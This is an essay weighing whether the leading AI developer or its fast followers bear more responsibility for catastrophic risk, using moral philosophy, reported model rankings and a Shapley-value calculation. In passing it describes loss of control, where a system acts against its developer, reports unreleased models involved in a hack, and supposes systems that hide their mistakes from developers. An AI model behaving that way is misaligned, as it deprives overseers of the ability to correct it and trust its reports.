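# Whether the Leading AI Developer Bears More Responsibility for Catastrophic Risk than Its Fast Followers

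## What it means to lead, to follow and to be responsible

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of the people who build these systems think they could cause a catastrophe, meaning deaths on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. The companies compete, and each new ability appears at one of them first and at the others some months later.

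Some people hold the leading AI developer more responsible for catastrophic risk than its followers, because it makes advances that others copy and sets the pace for everyone. Others hold the followers more responsible, because they copy knowingly and often take less care.

### A simple case

Suppose that in January company A trains the first system that can find unknown flaws in the software of power grids and hospitals and write working attacks that exploit them. A vets its customers, watches how they use the system, and guards the system's weights, the numbers learned in training that would let anyone who stole them run a copy. After reading about A's result, company B's managers move money and staff to match it, and in July B trains a system with the same ability. B runs few checks and sells access to anyone with a credit card. No attack has happened yet, but the chance of one is higher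 than it was in December.

The capability frontier is the highest level of ability that any AI system, released or not, has reached at a given time. A's system sets the frontier from January, so A is the frontier leader. B is a fast follower, which is a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader, helped by the leader having shown it can be done. The lead is the time between the leader and the next developer reaching a capability, which here is six months.

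The acceleration effect is the extra risk that exists because the leader's progress made followers arrive sooner. Its size cannot be calculated from the length of the lead alone. Suppose A finishes its system in January and B finishes its own in July, a lead of six months. If B would have finished in September working alone, A brought B's system forward by two months. If B would have needed three years from January, A brought it forward by two and a half years. If B would have finished in July whatever A did, A's progress added nothing to the risk from B's system. Measuring the effect therefore requires an estimate of when B would have finished without A's progress.

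Leading developers do treat acceleration as real. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". They would also protect a commercial advantage, so they are weak evidence of how large the acceleration is.

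### How an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe

AI could lead to catastrophe by two main routes, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack a country's infrastructure. In loss of control, the system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop or correct it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a November release, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build more capable AI. Self-improvement matters to both routes because it can shorten the time people have to prepare for more capable systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models in the release Critical for cybersecurity and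 High for biology and chemistry, but only the stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High for self-improvement.

Misuse by an outsider requires access to the system, through a public release, a customer account or theft. Loss of control requires neither an outsider nor a release, and can begin on the developer's own computers. Keeping a dangerous system internal therefore reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders much more than the risk of loss of control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety events to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

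The date when a real company crosses a threshold is also less clear than the January date in the example. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data. If a developer and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, the public will often learn only roughly, and late, which developer crossed it first.

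### Cause, blame and duty

"Company A is more responsible than company B" can mean that A caused more of the risk, that A deserves more blame, or that A has the stronger duty to do something now. People often confuse these meanings, but A can be more responsible in one sense and not in another.

The risk a company causes is the difference between how likely a catastrophe is with the company's actions and how likely it would have been without them. The company's intentions don't affect this difference. If A had never built its system, the world would not have that system, and B's might also arrive later. If only B had held back, the world would still have A's system but not B's, which is badly guarded.

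Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have found out, what choices they had and how much care they took. Suppose A's engineers had no good reason to expect that their training run would produce a system able to attack power grids, and took every reasonable precaution once they discovered that it could. A might then have caused most of the added risk, by speeding up B and several others, yet deserve little blame for it. Conversely, suppose thieves had copied A's weights and posted them online by June, and B carelessly released its own system in July. B's release would add almost nothing to the danger, since anyone who wanted such a system could already get one. But if B's managers didn't know about the theft, they were still reckless, because as far as they knew they were giving people a new weapon.

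A duty to act now depends on who can reduce the danger from here, by how much and at what sacrifice, so it can shift from one company to another even though nothing about their past conduct has changed. In March only A has the system, and only A can warn the makers of the vulnerable software in time for them to repair it. In August the quickest way to lower the risk is for B to restrict access to its system. A still has a duty too, and might help by sharing its methods for screening customers. A company can have such a duty without having done anything wrong, just as a doctor who comes upon a road accident has a duty to the injured without having caused the crash.

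Some current proposals rest on forward-looking duties like these. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea and would also require the company to have offered the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Such rules would restrain a company because of what it is about to do, so nobody would need to settle who started the race before applying them.

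Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, without justifying the step. Some people show that the leader shortened everyone's timetable and conclude that it is guilty, but guilt depends on what its staff could foresee. Others show that followers are careless and conclude that the leader may carry on as before, but a careless rival might be a reason for the leader to publish less or slow down.

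### Who is in front

The role of leader can pass quickly from one developer to another, as it did in the autumn of 2026. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models from many developers, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's best model had 50. One day later, Google took the lead when its newest model scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

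Google led for about two weeks, and within three weeks it had fallen from first to third even though its best model had improved. By 10 November Anthropic was back at the top of the rankings with a new model, according to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's score as 65. OpenAI moved into second place on 17 November, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. The next day Google released a model slightly better than the one that had led in October, but it ranked third, with 61 points, in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

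Gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of which company is ahead, because the order depends on what the testers choose to measure. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, under the new version of the index, the same two models scored 50 and 57. Scores also depend on the settings used. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 when allowed the most computation per task and 35 when allowed the least.

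No single company leads in everything, either. When Artificial Analysis launched the new index, Anthropic's models came first in four of the nine tests and OpenAI's in two, both scientific. Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI came first in one each. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result on one of the two coding tests, although it was twelve points behind the leader overall. For catastrophic risk, the relevant leader is the company ahead in the dangerous ability in question. The first company to build a system that can help design a pathogen may be behind in coding, and a general ranking will not show which company it is.

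More importantly, such rankings omit the models companies keep to themselves. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some of these models' results are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

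Using a chart from METR's assessment, Brinton estimates in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. Artificial Analysis uses a different capability scale from the chart's, so the five points can't simply be added to Anthropic's place in its ranking. The real gap may have been wider, because the chart dates an internal model from the day most employees could use it and leaves out any earlier period when only a few researchers had it.

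An internal model can also help its developer pull further ahead. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the weeks before GPT-6 Astra's general release. He called the model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and wrote that his team had brought some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of his own product, but it describes a lead growing without outsiders being able to see it.

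Release dates are the easiest evidence to find about which company led, but they can reverse the true order. If A had kept its January system secret and B had released its own in July, every public ranking would have shown B as the leader and, once A released, A as the company catching up. Secrecy also gives rivals less to copy, although rumours and departing employees reveal some information.

### The two claims

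People who hold the leader more responsible argue first that A showed every company able to follow that the system could be built. Before January, B's investors would have been betting on something that might be impossible; afterwards they were paying to repeat a known result. A's one decision therefore influenced the arrival of many systems, while each follower added only its own. A's safeguards, however good, protect people only from A's system. A's release also led rivals that would have tested for another half-year to release early, because their customers were leaving for A. Everyone who needed to prepare, including the engineers who repair hospital software and the governments that write the rules, had less time as a result. With nobody ahead of it, A could also have slowed the frontier by slowing down, which no follower could do. And because no rival already had the system, A could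 not defend itself as B can with the replaceability argument, the claim that an act matters little, or is excused, because someone else would have done it anyway.

People who hold the followers more responsible argue first that B could read about the danger before it spent any money, while A had to act under uncertainty. B's managers then freely chose to build the system and skip the checks. A had kept its own dangerous system under careful control, but B added a second that anyone could use. Since attackers look for the easiest way in, A's precautions stopped protecting the power grid once B released its system. B also took away the time that A's lead had provided. A company with no close rival can take a year to test its system, but with B six months behind, each month of caution threatens A's position, so A is under pressure to hurry. Followers also outnumber the leader, and a dangerous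 ability spreads only if some of them decide to copy it. Each of them could have declined, or at least matched the safeguards that A had already shown to be workable.

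## Moral arguments about going first and copying

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about how to judge one person who makes a harm possible and another who then brings it about. Their examples involve guns, poison and weapons research, but the same principles underlie the two claims about AI companies. Suppose again that in January company A trains the first system able to attack power grids, and that in July company B builds an equally capable system and sells it with few checks.

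### The two cases, step by step

Critics of the leader can put their case like this:

1. By building its system, A made it easier and more tempting for other companies to build one.
2. A could foresee that some companies would do so, and that some of those would be careless.
3. While A was alone in front, it had more power than any other company to slow the frontier.
4. A company that foreseeably enables others to do something dangerous, and is best placed to prevent it, bears more responsibility than any one of those others.
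5. Therefore A bears more responsibility than B.

Whether A enabled B is a question of fact. If B would have finished in July whatever A did, the argument against A fails. A could also have held back the frontier only until another company reached the same point. Even if the facts favour A's critics, their argument still depends on the moral principle in step 4. People who blame followers reject that principle because B's managers could have chosen not to follow.

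Critics of the follower can argue as follows:

1. B made the last free choice before an unguarded system went on sale.
2. B knew more about the danger when it chose than A had known in January.
3. B cannot excuse itself by pointing out that A did it first.
4. A company that freely and knowingly does something dangerous bears more responsibility than a company that made it possible.
5. Therefore B bears more responsibility than A.

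In cases of misuse, this argument's appeal to the last free choice clears B as well as A. If one of B's customers uses the system to shut down a hospital, the customer made the last free choice and, on this view, takes all the responsibility. To blame B, its critics have to accept that a company can be responsible for what other people freely do with the things it supplies, and then they can't clear A merely because B chose freely. In a loss of control there is no malicious customer, so B's decision may be the last human choice before the harm.

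### Intervening agency

In English and American courts, a later person's free choice often ends an earlier person's responsibility. This is called intervening agency, and the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a classic account of it in *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes their rule that the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The rule applies only if the two were not acting together and the second person intended the harm or recklessly risked it.

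Hart and Honoré based the rule on how people explain events. A fire needs oxygen, but nobody investigating a house fire names oxygen as the cause, because oxygen is normally there. Investigators look for something abnormal, and they usually stop tracing the explanation back once they find a new and independent cause. John Gardner's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of a man who stabs someone. The victim would have survived the wound, but he drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. The stabbing contributed to his death by putting him in the ambulance, but courts are unlikely to hold the attacker responsible for the drowning.

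In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers concludes from psychological experiments that people identify causes by looking for what was abnormal or freely chosen, much as Hart and Honoré thought. That supports their account of common sense, but common sense could still be wrong about who is to blame.

B seems to fit the rule well. Its managers acted freely and deliberately, knew about the danger, competed with A instead of cooperating, and recklessly skipped the checks. As a moral principle, however, the rule oddly gives A less responsibility for reckless followers, the ones it had most reason to worry about, than for careful ones. Suppose company C also copies A but matches all of A's safeguards, and C's system still escapes control and damages a power grid. Because C was not reckless, the rule would not clear A of this harm, but it would clear A if the same harm came through B.

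Gardner raises the more general difficulty that, although a full explanation of the drowning has to mention the bridge, it is hard to see why that should remove the stabbing from the explanation. He suggests that the law here partly determines which risks a person must bear. People bear more of the risk of what they give others a reason to do than of what they only give others an opportunity to do. On that view, it matters how A led. If thieves copied A's weights from a secret project, A gave them an opportunity. If A launched a product and took B's customers, it also gave B a strong reason to follow.

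Courts sometimes hold one party responsible for harm that another freely chose to cause. In a leading English case of 1970, young offenders vandalised some yachts while on an outing run by a government department. On Gardner's account, the department was responsible because the offenders' behaviour was fairly predictable.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), denied that intervening agents have any special moral status. He tentatively suggested that they seem to reduce an earlier person's responsibility because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. If he is right, A's responsibility depends on how far it could foresee and control B's behaviour. Companies that compete for the same customers watch one another's results closely, so A could hardly claim to be surprised at being copied. It could more plausibly say that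 it had not expected anyone to sell such a system without checks, or that it could not have stopped them.

The foreseeability of the harm may not fully determine A's responsibility. Gardner notes that courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and, separately, whether the step that led to it was extraordinary. Suppose B's managers knowingly sold the system to terrorists. A could foresee that someone might use a copied system to attack a power grid, but it had little reason to expect a rival company to sell one to terrorists. It seems wrong to hold A as responsible as it would be if B had only been careless, even though the damage is the same.

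Some philosophers think that a person whose action leads to harm through someone else's free choice can be just as much to blame as if they had caused the harm directly. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues this using characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, and knows that Mouzone murdered a man whom Omar loved. He tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same chance of success. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions, and that Omar is presumably fully to blame too when he pulls the trigger.

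One objection is that nobody can cause another person's free action, so Omar alone is responsible for the killing. Blomberg replies that this would make ordinary life hard to understand. For example, asking a stranger for directions causes the stranger to answer, even though the stranger is free to keep walking.

A differs from Stringer because A does not want B to sell a dangerous system. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can be responsible for it but is not fully to blame. On this view, A would bear some blame for B's conduct, but less than if A had intended it. A's blame would be reduced because of what A intended and knew, not because B acted freely.

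Bazargan-Forward asks whether people act worse when they use an opening that someone else has left. In the example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages some property. Both are accountable to the property's owners, who could demand compensation from the worker if the vandal escaped. But the vandal has also wronged the worker, by using his mistake for an end he rejects and so making him liable for the damage. The worker had no such power over the vandal, since he could give her an opportunity but could not make her take it. Other things being equal, then, the vandal has committed two wrongs and the worker one.

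On this view, B's free choice makes B responsible too, but A remains responsible, and B will often be the worse of the two. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether the second person's choice makes the first person's conduct less bad. His argument applies only to people who did something wrong by creating the opening. If A had good reasons to build its system and took proper care, it is more like a worker who locked the bulldozer but had it stolen by a skilled thief.

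The other extreme is a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it from his car in a high-crime area. Bazargan-Forward thinks a murderer who picks up one of the guns still wrongs the man by making him accountable for the killing, but that the man would be a hypocrite to complain. A leader that released a dangerous system to everyone would be in much the same position if it complained about its imitators.

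The enabler usually imposes less risk as well, because the harm occurs only if someone else then decides to act, and they might not. Suppose A's result makes B 50 percentage points more likely to sell an unguarded system, and each such system has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. A has added 2 percentage points of risk through B, while B adds 4 if it sells the system. But if A has the same effect on five companies, it has added nearly 10 points in total, more than any one of them. Bazargan-Forward accepts that an enabler can impose the greater risk, and a leader with many followers is a likely example.

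### What the follower knew

By July, B's managers knew much that A had to guess at when it started its training run, so B could not claim to have been surprised, though A perhaps could. Knowing what you are doing and understanding its moral significance are two of Blomberg's conditions for being responsible for it.

A's ignorance ended once it had tested its system. When A later chose whom to sell to, what to publish and whether to train a more powerful successor, it knew at least as much about the danger as anyone else. B's greater knowledge is therefore a reason to judge A less harshly for its original decision to build the system, but it does little to excuse A's later decisions.

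Ignorance doesn't always excuse the original decision either. The worker who left his keys in the bulldozer may never have thought about vandals, but Bazargan-Forward holds him accountable because he was in a position to know the risk. A company that expects its systems to become dangerous but doesn't know when has reason to test for danger during training.

Secrecy like Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence can also leave followers with less warning of dangers, as well as less to copy. Suppose the leader discovered that its training method produced systems that hid their mistakes from their developers, and told nobody. A follower might use the same method in good faith, and the leader would then know more about the danger in the follower's system than the follower did.

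None of this makes "A did it first" an excuse. A person who loots a shop after someone else has broken the window is still a thief. To excuse itself, B would have to make the stronger claim that its own system made no difference, because the capability already existed.

### If I don't do it, someone else will

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber overseer could use the same argument. Few people would take it seriously from them, but anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

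Glover doesn't think it works to reply, as people often do, by asking what would happen if everyone behaved like the scientist. He argues that a fair version of the question has to describe the scientist's situation fully, including the equally skilled replacement waiting for the job. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone with a willing replacement took such jobs, and the answer is again that refusing would have changed little.

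Glover thinks the side effects of the choice offer a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work. His refusal might also make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, while accepting the job would make it more respectable. Doing work he disapproves of could also damage his honesty and self-respect. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have a good case for taking the job, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have a large effect. By this test, the frontier leader has one of the weakest claims to the excuse, since its competitors, investors and governments would all notice if it refused to build something.

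Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's action makes others more likely to do the same. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people sell. An AI race can work similarly. If A speeds up because B is close behind, and B speeds up because A is ahead, each is right that the other is going fast. But neither can assume that the other would have gone as fast anyway, because the other is partly responding to its speed.

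Both companies can use the replaceability argument. B can say that the capability already existed, while A can say that a rival would soon have led in its place. A's claim is often plausible, given how quickly the lead changed hands in the autumn of 2026, but it is a prediction about something that never happened. Usually A can show at most that a rival would have arrived later, so it is still responsible for any time by which it brought the danger forward. Outsiders can check B's claim, but it may not help B much, because A's system had safeguards and B's unguarded version gave attackers something new. Some companies' safety policies use a related idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what comparable systems already pose.

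If both excuses succeed, no company is responsible for a catastrophe that the companies' own systems caused. Gardner describes a similar puzzle in law, in which two hunters, acting independently, shoot a third hunter through the heart at the same moment. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If a person caused a death only when the victim would otherwise have lived, neither hunter would have caused this one, even though their shots killed the victim.

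Some legal theorists, including Hart and Honoré, therefore prefer another test, under which an act contributes to a harm if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Each bullet meets this test because it was enough to kill the victim when combined with ordinary facts about his body, and those facts alone would not have killed him. The test also helps answer A's excuse that a rival might have led instead. A murderer is still a murderer even if another gunman was waiting round the corner. Similarly, if B built its system by following A's example, A's work was part of what actually produced that system, while the rival that might have led was not.

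Parfit (1984) gives a moral reply in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is to consider only the effects of single acts and ignore the combined effects of a set of acts. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off than he would otherwise have been, but both act wrongly, because together they kill him. For Parfit, the people who together harm someone are only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so a company that built nothing and helped nobody would not be included.

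Parfit still gives replaceability some weight. In another of his examples, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be the fourth, but someone else will take your place if you leave, and elsewhere you could save ten other people on your own. You should leave, because then 110 people will live instead of 100. So what other people would do can matter a great deal to what you ought to do. If a reckless company would certainly have led in A's place, that could count in favour of A's decision to build. This consideration is central to the case for staying in front, but it does not excuse A for leading recklessly itself.

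A late follower might make the more modest claim that when nine companies already sell such systems, a tenth adds too little to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred hungry bandits. On their first raid on a village of a hundred people, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. They then begin to have moral doubts, so on the second raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, a tiny contribution counts as a small fraction of the harm, so if a hundred such acts together do noticeable damage, each has done a hundredth of it.

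He treats cases with a sharp threshold differently. One more vote for a candidate who has already won by a thousand doesn't change who wins. If an attacker needs only one unguarded system, the first company to sell one crosses the threshold, and the tenth may add almost nothing to the risk. Loss of control is more like the case of the beans, because each new system might escape its developer's control. The tenth company therefore has a better excuse when the risk is misuse than when it is loss of control.

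The objection from fairness does not depend on effects. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), course notes on Glover, compares voting with pushing a car. Someone who stops pushing makes the others work harder, but someone who doesn't vote may not. Glover thinks this difference matters, but people who care about fairness can reply that failing to do your part is wrong even if it makes nobody worse off. If other companies are holding back from a dangerous product and B profits from their restraint, B treats them unfairly, however little risk it adds.

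### Blame is not a fixed sum

Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that more than one person can be responsible for the same outcome, and that no one's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. On his view, greater responsibility for B does not by itself mean less for A.

Indiana University's *Who is responsible* illustrates the implications of the cake picture with Shirley Jackson's story about a village of some 300 people who stone a neighbour to death. If the villagers divided the blame equally, each would bear one three-hundredth of it, and a murderer could escape nearly all blame by recruiting enough helpers. Similarly, AI companies A and B would become less blameworthy each time another careless company joined the race, even if their own conduct hadn't changed.

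Common-law courts normally treat everyone who made a substantial contribution to a harm as responsible for all of it. Gardner traces the temptation to think of causing as a finite amount to be shared out partly to the fact that a victim's damages are finite. Formulas that give A and B shares adding up to 100% may be useful for dividing costs or risk, but they do not show that blame is divided this way.

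A's actions can still affect how much blame B deserves. If A published a false safety report and B reasonably relied on it, B would be less to blame for the resulting accident, because B's managers had good reason to think the system was safe. They would be just as excusable if a faulty instrument had misled them, and since an instrument can't be blamed, their excuse doesn't depend on shifting blame to A.

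McMahan, in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, discusses Frances Kamm's claim in *Intricate Ethics* that when one person acts on another's behalf, all responsibility for the bad effects may pass to the person who gave the instructions. Even if this is right, it doesn't apply to B, which built its system to compete with A, not on A's instructions.

Blaming a company doesn't necessarily excuse its staff either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree about whether a group can be a moral agent. Those who think it can may blame both B and the managers who decided to skip the checks.

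Saying that B is more to blame than A is therefore a comparison. Both companies can be seriously to blame, and evidence that B behaved worse does not make A any less so.

### A greater duty without greater blame

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young considered problems such as sweatshops, where shoppers, retailers and factory owners all keep a harmful system going, often while obeying the law and accepted rules. She argued that everyone whose actions help produce such an injustice shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, whether or not they deserve blame for it. Looking for the guilty party can be right when someone has broken the rules, but it won't change the system by itself.

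These responsibilities are not equal. Young proposed four considerations for deciding what each person should do: their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to use existing organisations to act together. She was writing about injustice, and a race between AI companies isn't necessarily unjust, but it has a similar structure because several companies produce the danger together and none of them can end it alone.

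By these tests, A could have the greater duty even if B deserves more blame. A has a system that nobody else has, so it has unusual power over how quickly the danger spreads. It probably earns the most from being ahead, and governments and other companies are likely to listen if it proposes common rules. Critics use A's power to slow the frontier as a reason to blame it, but that power more directly supports a duty, which depends on what A can do now, whatever it foresaw or intended when it started. If B takes the lead, much of that duty passes to B.

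Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objected that Young separates duty from blame too sharply, because people who have a responsibility to act and do nothing eventually become guilty of failing to act. The objection is strong in A's case. In March, A may have done nothing wrong and may just be the only company able to warn the people who maintain hospital software. If it still has not warned them by June, it is to blame, and it will still be to blame after B releases a more dangerous system in July.

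## Calculating the shares of one leader and one follower

We can ask how many percentage points of risk each company adds, even though blame may not divide the same way. The numbers used here for A and B are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company. A's system adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe each year it exists, and B's badly guarded system adds 3 points a year. A finishes in January and B finishes six months later, but without A's progress B would have needed 18 months. The calculation covers the three years after A finishes.

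### Four totals and two contributions

Finding each company's contribution requires the total risk in four situations, including those in which only one of them builds a system.

| Who builds | Risk from A's system | Risk from B's system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 3 years × 1 = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only B | 0 | 1.5 years × 3 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 3 years × 1 = 3 | 2.5 years × 3 = 7.5 | 10.5 |

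A company's but-for contribution is how much lower the total risk would be if it had not taken part. A's is 10.5 − 4.5 = 6 points, and B's is 10.5 − 3 = 7.5 points. Together they come to 13.5 points, 3 more than the total risk. The extra 3 points are the acceleration effect, because A brought B's system forward by one year and that system adds 3 points a year. Both contributions include these points because they would not exist if either company had stayed out.

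Each figure is still correct by itself. If B is certain to go ahead, A can lower the risk by 6 points by staying out. But A's critics could correctly say that 57% of the risk would disappear without A, and B's critics that 71% would disappear without B. These percentages add up to 129%, so they can't be shares of the same total.

Epidemiologists meet this problem when a disease has several causes. Smoking, inactivity and a poor diet may all contribute to the same heart attack, which is then attributed to each of them. As *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains, the percentages attributed to different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) studied stroke by imagining removing its causes one at a time. Improving everyone's diet would prevent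 some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure, which leaves fewer strokes to attribute to blood pressure afterwards. They averaged the results over many orders of removal to get shares that add up.

Good effects can be double-counted too. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) describes a charity that spends $1 million on malaria nets and thereby attracts $400,000 from a foundation, which would otherwise have spent the money on something half as valuable. The charity's but-for contribution is $1.2 million and the foundation's is $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, but the total value is $1.4 million. The extra $200,000 corresponds to the acceleration effect, since it exists only because both donors took part.

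### Three ways to charge the acceleration effect

A adds 3 points by itself, and B would have added 4.5 without A. The other 3 of the 10.5 points come from the acceleration effect, and dividing the full total between the companies requires deciding which of them is responsible for that effect.

| Who bears the 3 points | A's points | B's points | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 7.5 | 29% |
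| Both equally | 4.5 | 6 | 43% |
| A | 6 | 4.5 | 57% |

The equal split is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Two companies can join in only two orders. If A joins first, it adds 3 points and B then adds 7.5. If B joins first, it adds 4.5 points and A then adds 6. A's average is (3 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4.5 points, and B's is (7.5 + 4.5) ÷ 2 = 6. The other two rules each use just one of these orders, so they assign the whole acceleration effect to the company that joins second.

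Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953) and showed that three axioms determine it uniquely. Modern accounts usually list four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a party that never makes a difference must get nothing, and two parties that always make the same difference must get the same share. Finally, a party's share of two problems taken together must equal the sum of its shares of each.

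A shortcut is to subtract what each party produces alone from what they produce together, which here leaves 10.5 − 3 − 4.5 = 3, and divide the remainder equally. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces this method to the economist John Harsanyi. Climate scientists do something similar to separate the effects of carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation on temperature. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that two of their methods, one of which divides the shared effects equally, give the Shapley value.

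*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a crash. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes, so they are certain to collide. If they had braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Even with both braking, the risk of a crash would have been 12%, which leaves 88 percentage points to divide. Braking by the first car would have lowered the risk by 80 points if the second did not brake and by 48 if it did, so its share is the average, 64. For the second car the reductions are 40 and 8, so its share is 24. The first car gets the larger share because it could have done more to prevent the crash. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, though they think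 their method could help with that.

### The break-even acceleration

Which company has the larger share depends on how much A accelerated B. Suppose B still finishes after six months and A accelerated it by x years. The acceleration effect is then 3x points, and B would have added 7.5 − 3x points without A.

- With an equal split, A has 3 + 1.5x points and B has 7.5 − 1.5x. A's share is larger when 3x is more than 4.5, so the break-even point is 1.5 years.
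- If A bears the whole effect, it has 3 + 3x points and B has 7.5 − 3x. A's share is larger when 6x is more than 4.5, so the break-even point is 0.75 years.
- If B bears the whole effect, A has 3 points and B has 7.5, whatever x is.

In the original example, the acceleration x is one year, which lies between the two break-even points, so the choice of rule determines which company has the larger share. For other numbers, let T be the length of the period in years, L the lead, and a and b the yearly risks from A's and B's systems. The break-even value of x is T − L − aT/b if the companies split the effect of the acceleration equally, and half that if A bears all of it. Measuring the lag between two real companies gives L but not x.

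The largest possible x here is 2.5 years, so without A, B would not have finished within the three years. An equal split then gives A 6.75 points and B 3.75. Dehez's model of successive wrongdoers, who each add to a victim's injuries, assumes this kind of dependence, because the later ones could not have done any damage without the first. Assigning the whole effect to A would leave B with no share, however careless B was.

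### Changing one number at a time

The other inputs matter as well. Each row below changes one number from the original example.

| Change | Total risk | Acceleration effect | A's share if B bears the effect | A's share with an equal split | A's share if A bears the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 3 | 29% | 43% | 57% |
| A accelerates B by only one month | 10.5 | 0.25 | 29% | 30% | 31% |
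| B is as careful as A | 5.5 | 1 | 55% | 64% | 73% |
| The period is one year | 2.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| The period is six years | 22.5 | 3 | 27% | 33% | 40% |

If A brought B forward by only a month, the acceleration effect is a twelfth of 3 points, or 0.25 points, and it hardly matters who bears it. B's share is more than twice A's under every rule, so people who disagree about the morality of going first could still agree about the shares.

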